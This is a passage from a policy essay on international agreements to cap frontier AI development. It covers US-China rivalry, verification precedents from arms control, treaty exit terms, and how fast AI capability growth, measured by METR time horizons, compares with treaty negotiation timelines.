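Rivalry between the United States and China mainly affects whether talks begin. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A cap would preserve that lead, which gives China a reason to refuse or to demand large concessions. American officials may see the lead as too valuable to give up and too small to risk. Both governments would also worry about countries outside the agreement.

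AI rules are harder to verify than limits on missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and concluded that inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, while the biological weapons ban suffered from having none. Its cases also show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. Under START, each side could keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock, and the chemical weapons agency can carry out a challenge inspection at short notice that the state can't refuse. But missiles are large objects that inspectors can count, whereas the same AI chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may learn trade secrets.

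The nuclear treaties also had an institution ready. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it inspection duties, but an AI treaty would have to create its own agency. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a verified treaty would work as soon as it came into force. Guest was more hopeful and gave a 70 per cent chance that states would be following an agreement within six months of signing it.

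The money at stake affects the terms as well as the willingness to talk. Finke notes that companies would work hard to meet whatever condition ended the limits, whether or not AI had become safer. Yet governments are unlikely to sign without knowing how the limits end, and Finke writes that some see the lack of agreement on this as a barrier. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

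Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Postponing the hard question of when to resume would shorten the negotiation, but governments would have to argue about it later, while each company's investors waited for a resumption date.

### Legal time and technical time

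METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. If the trend lasted, the steps towards a treaty would contain the following numbers of doublings:

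| Period | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Finke's notice period for withdrawal | 4 months | 1 |
| American lead over China, as Finke assumes | 7 months | 2 |
| Cluster munitions talks, mandate to text | 15 months | 4 |
| Guest's forecast, lower bound | 2 years | 7 |
| Guest's forecast, central estimate | 4 years | 13 |
| Staged forecast for training limits, shock to entry into force | 5 years | 17 |
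| Guest's forecast, upper bound | 8 years | 27 |

Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests. As an illustration rather than a prediction, thirteen doublings would take just under four years and bring that to about 110 years of full-time work. Nobody could check such a figure, because no human has done the tasks for comparison. METR warns in its own title that its measurements are getting harder to make. Growth could slow if chips, electricity or money ran short, or speed up as AI does more of the research. Time horizons also cover tasks with clear goals, mostly in software, and do not directly measure danger.

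International law would still lag behind AI even if AI progress slowed. At one doubling every seven months, four years would contain about seven doublings, enough to turn 27 hours into a year and a half of full-time work.

The leading country could change during the talks, since a three-year negotiation is five times as long as the American lead. The rules would also become outdated. Finke points out that a cap on computing power would not halt progress, because developers would keep finding better data and training methods. A limit that looked strict at the start of the talks could permit far more capable models by the time it took effect.

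The tentative draft would let the head of the new agency change the computing thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it by majority vote. This is a faster version of the Montreal Protocol's adjustments and would probably keep the rules current. However, it would also let an international official lower the legal limit on American and Chinese companies overnight, and neither government is likely to sign such an agreement soon.
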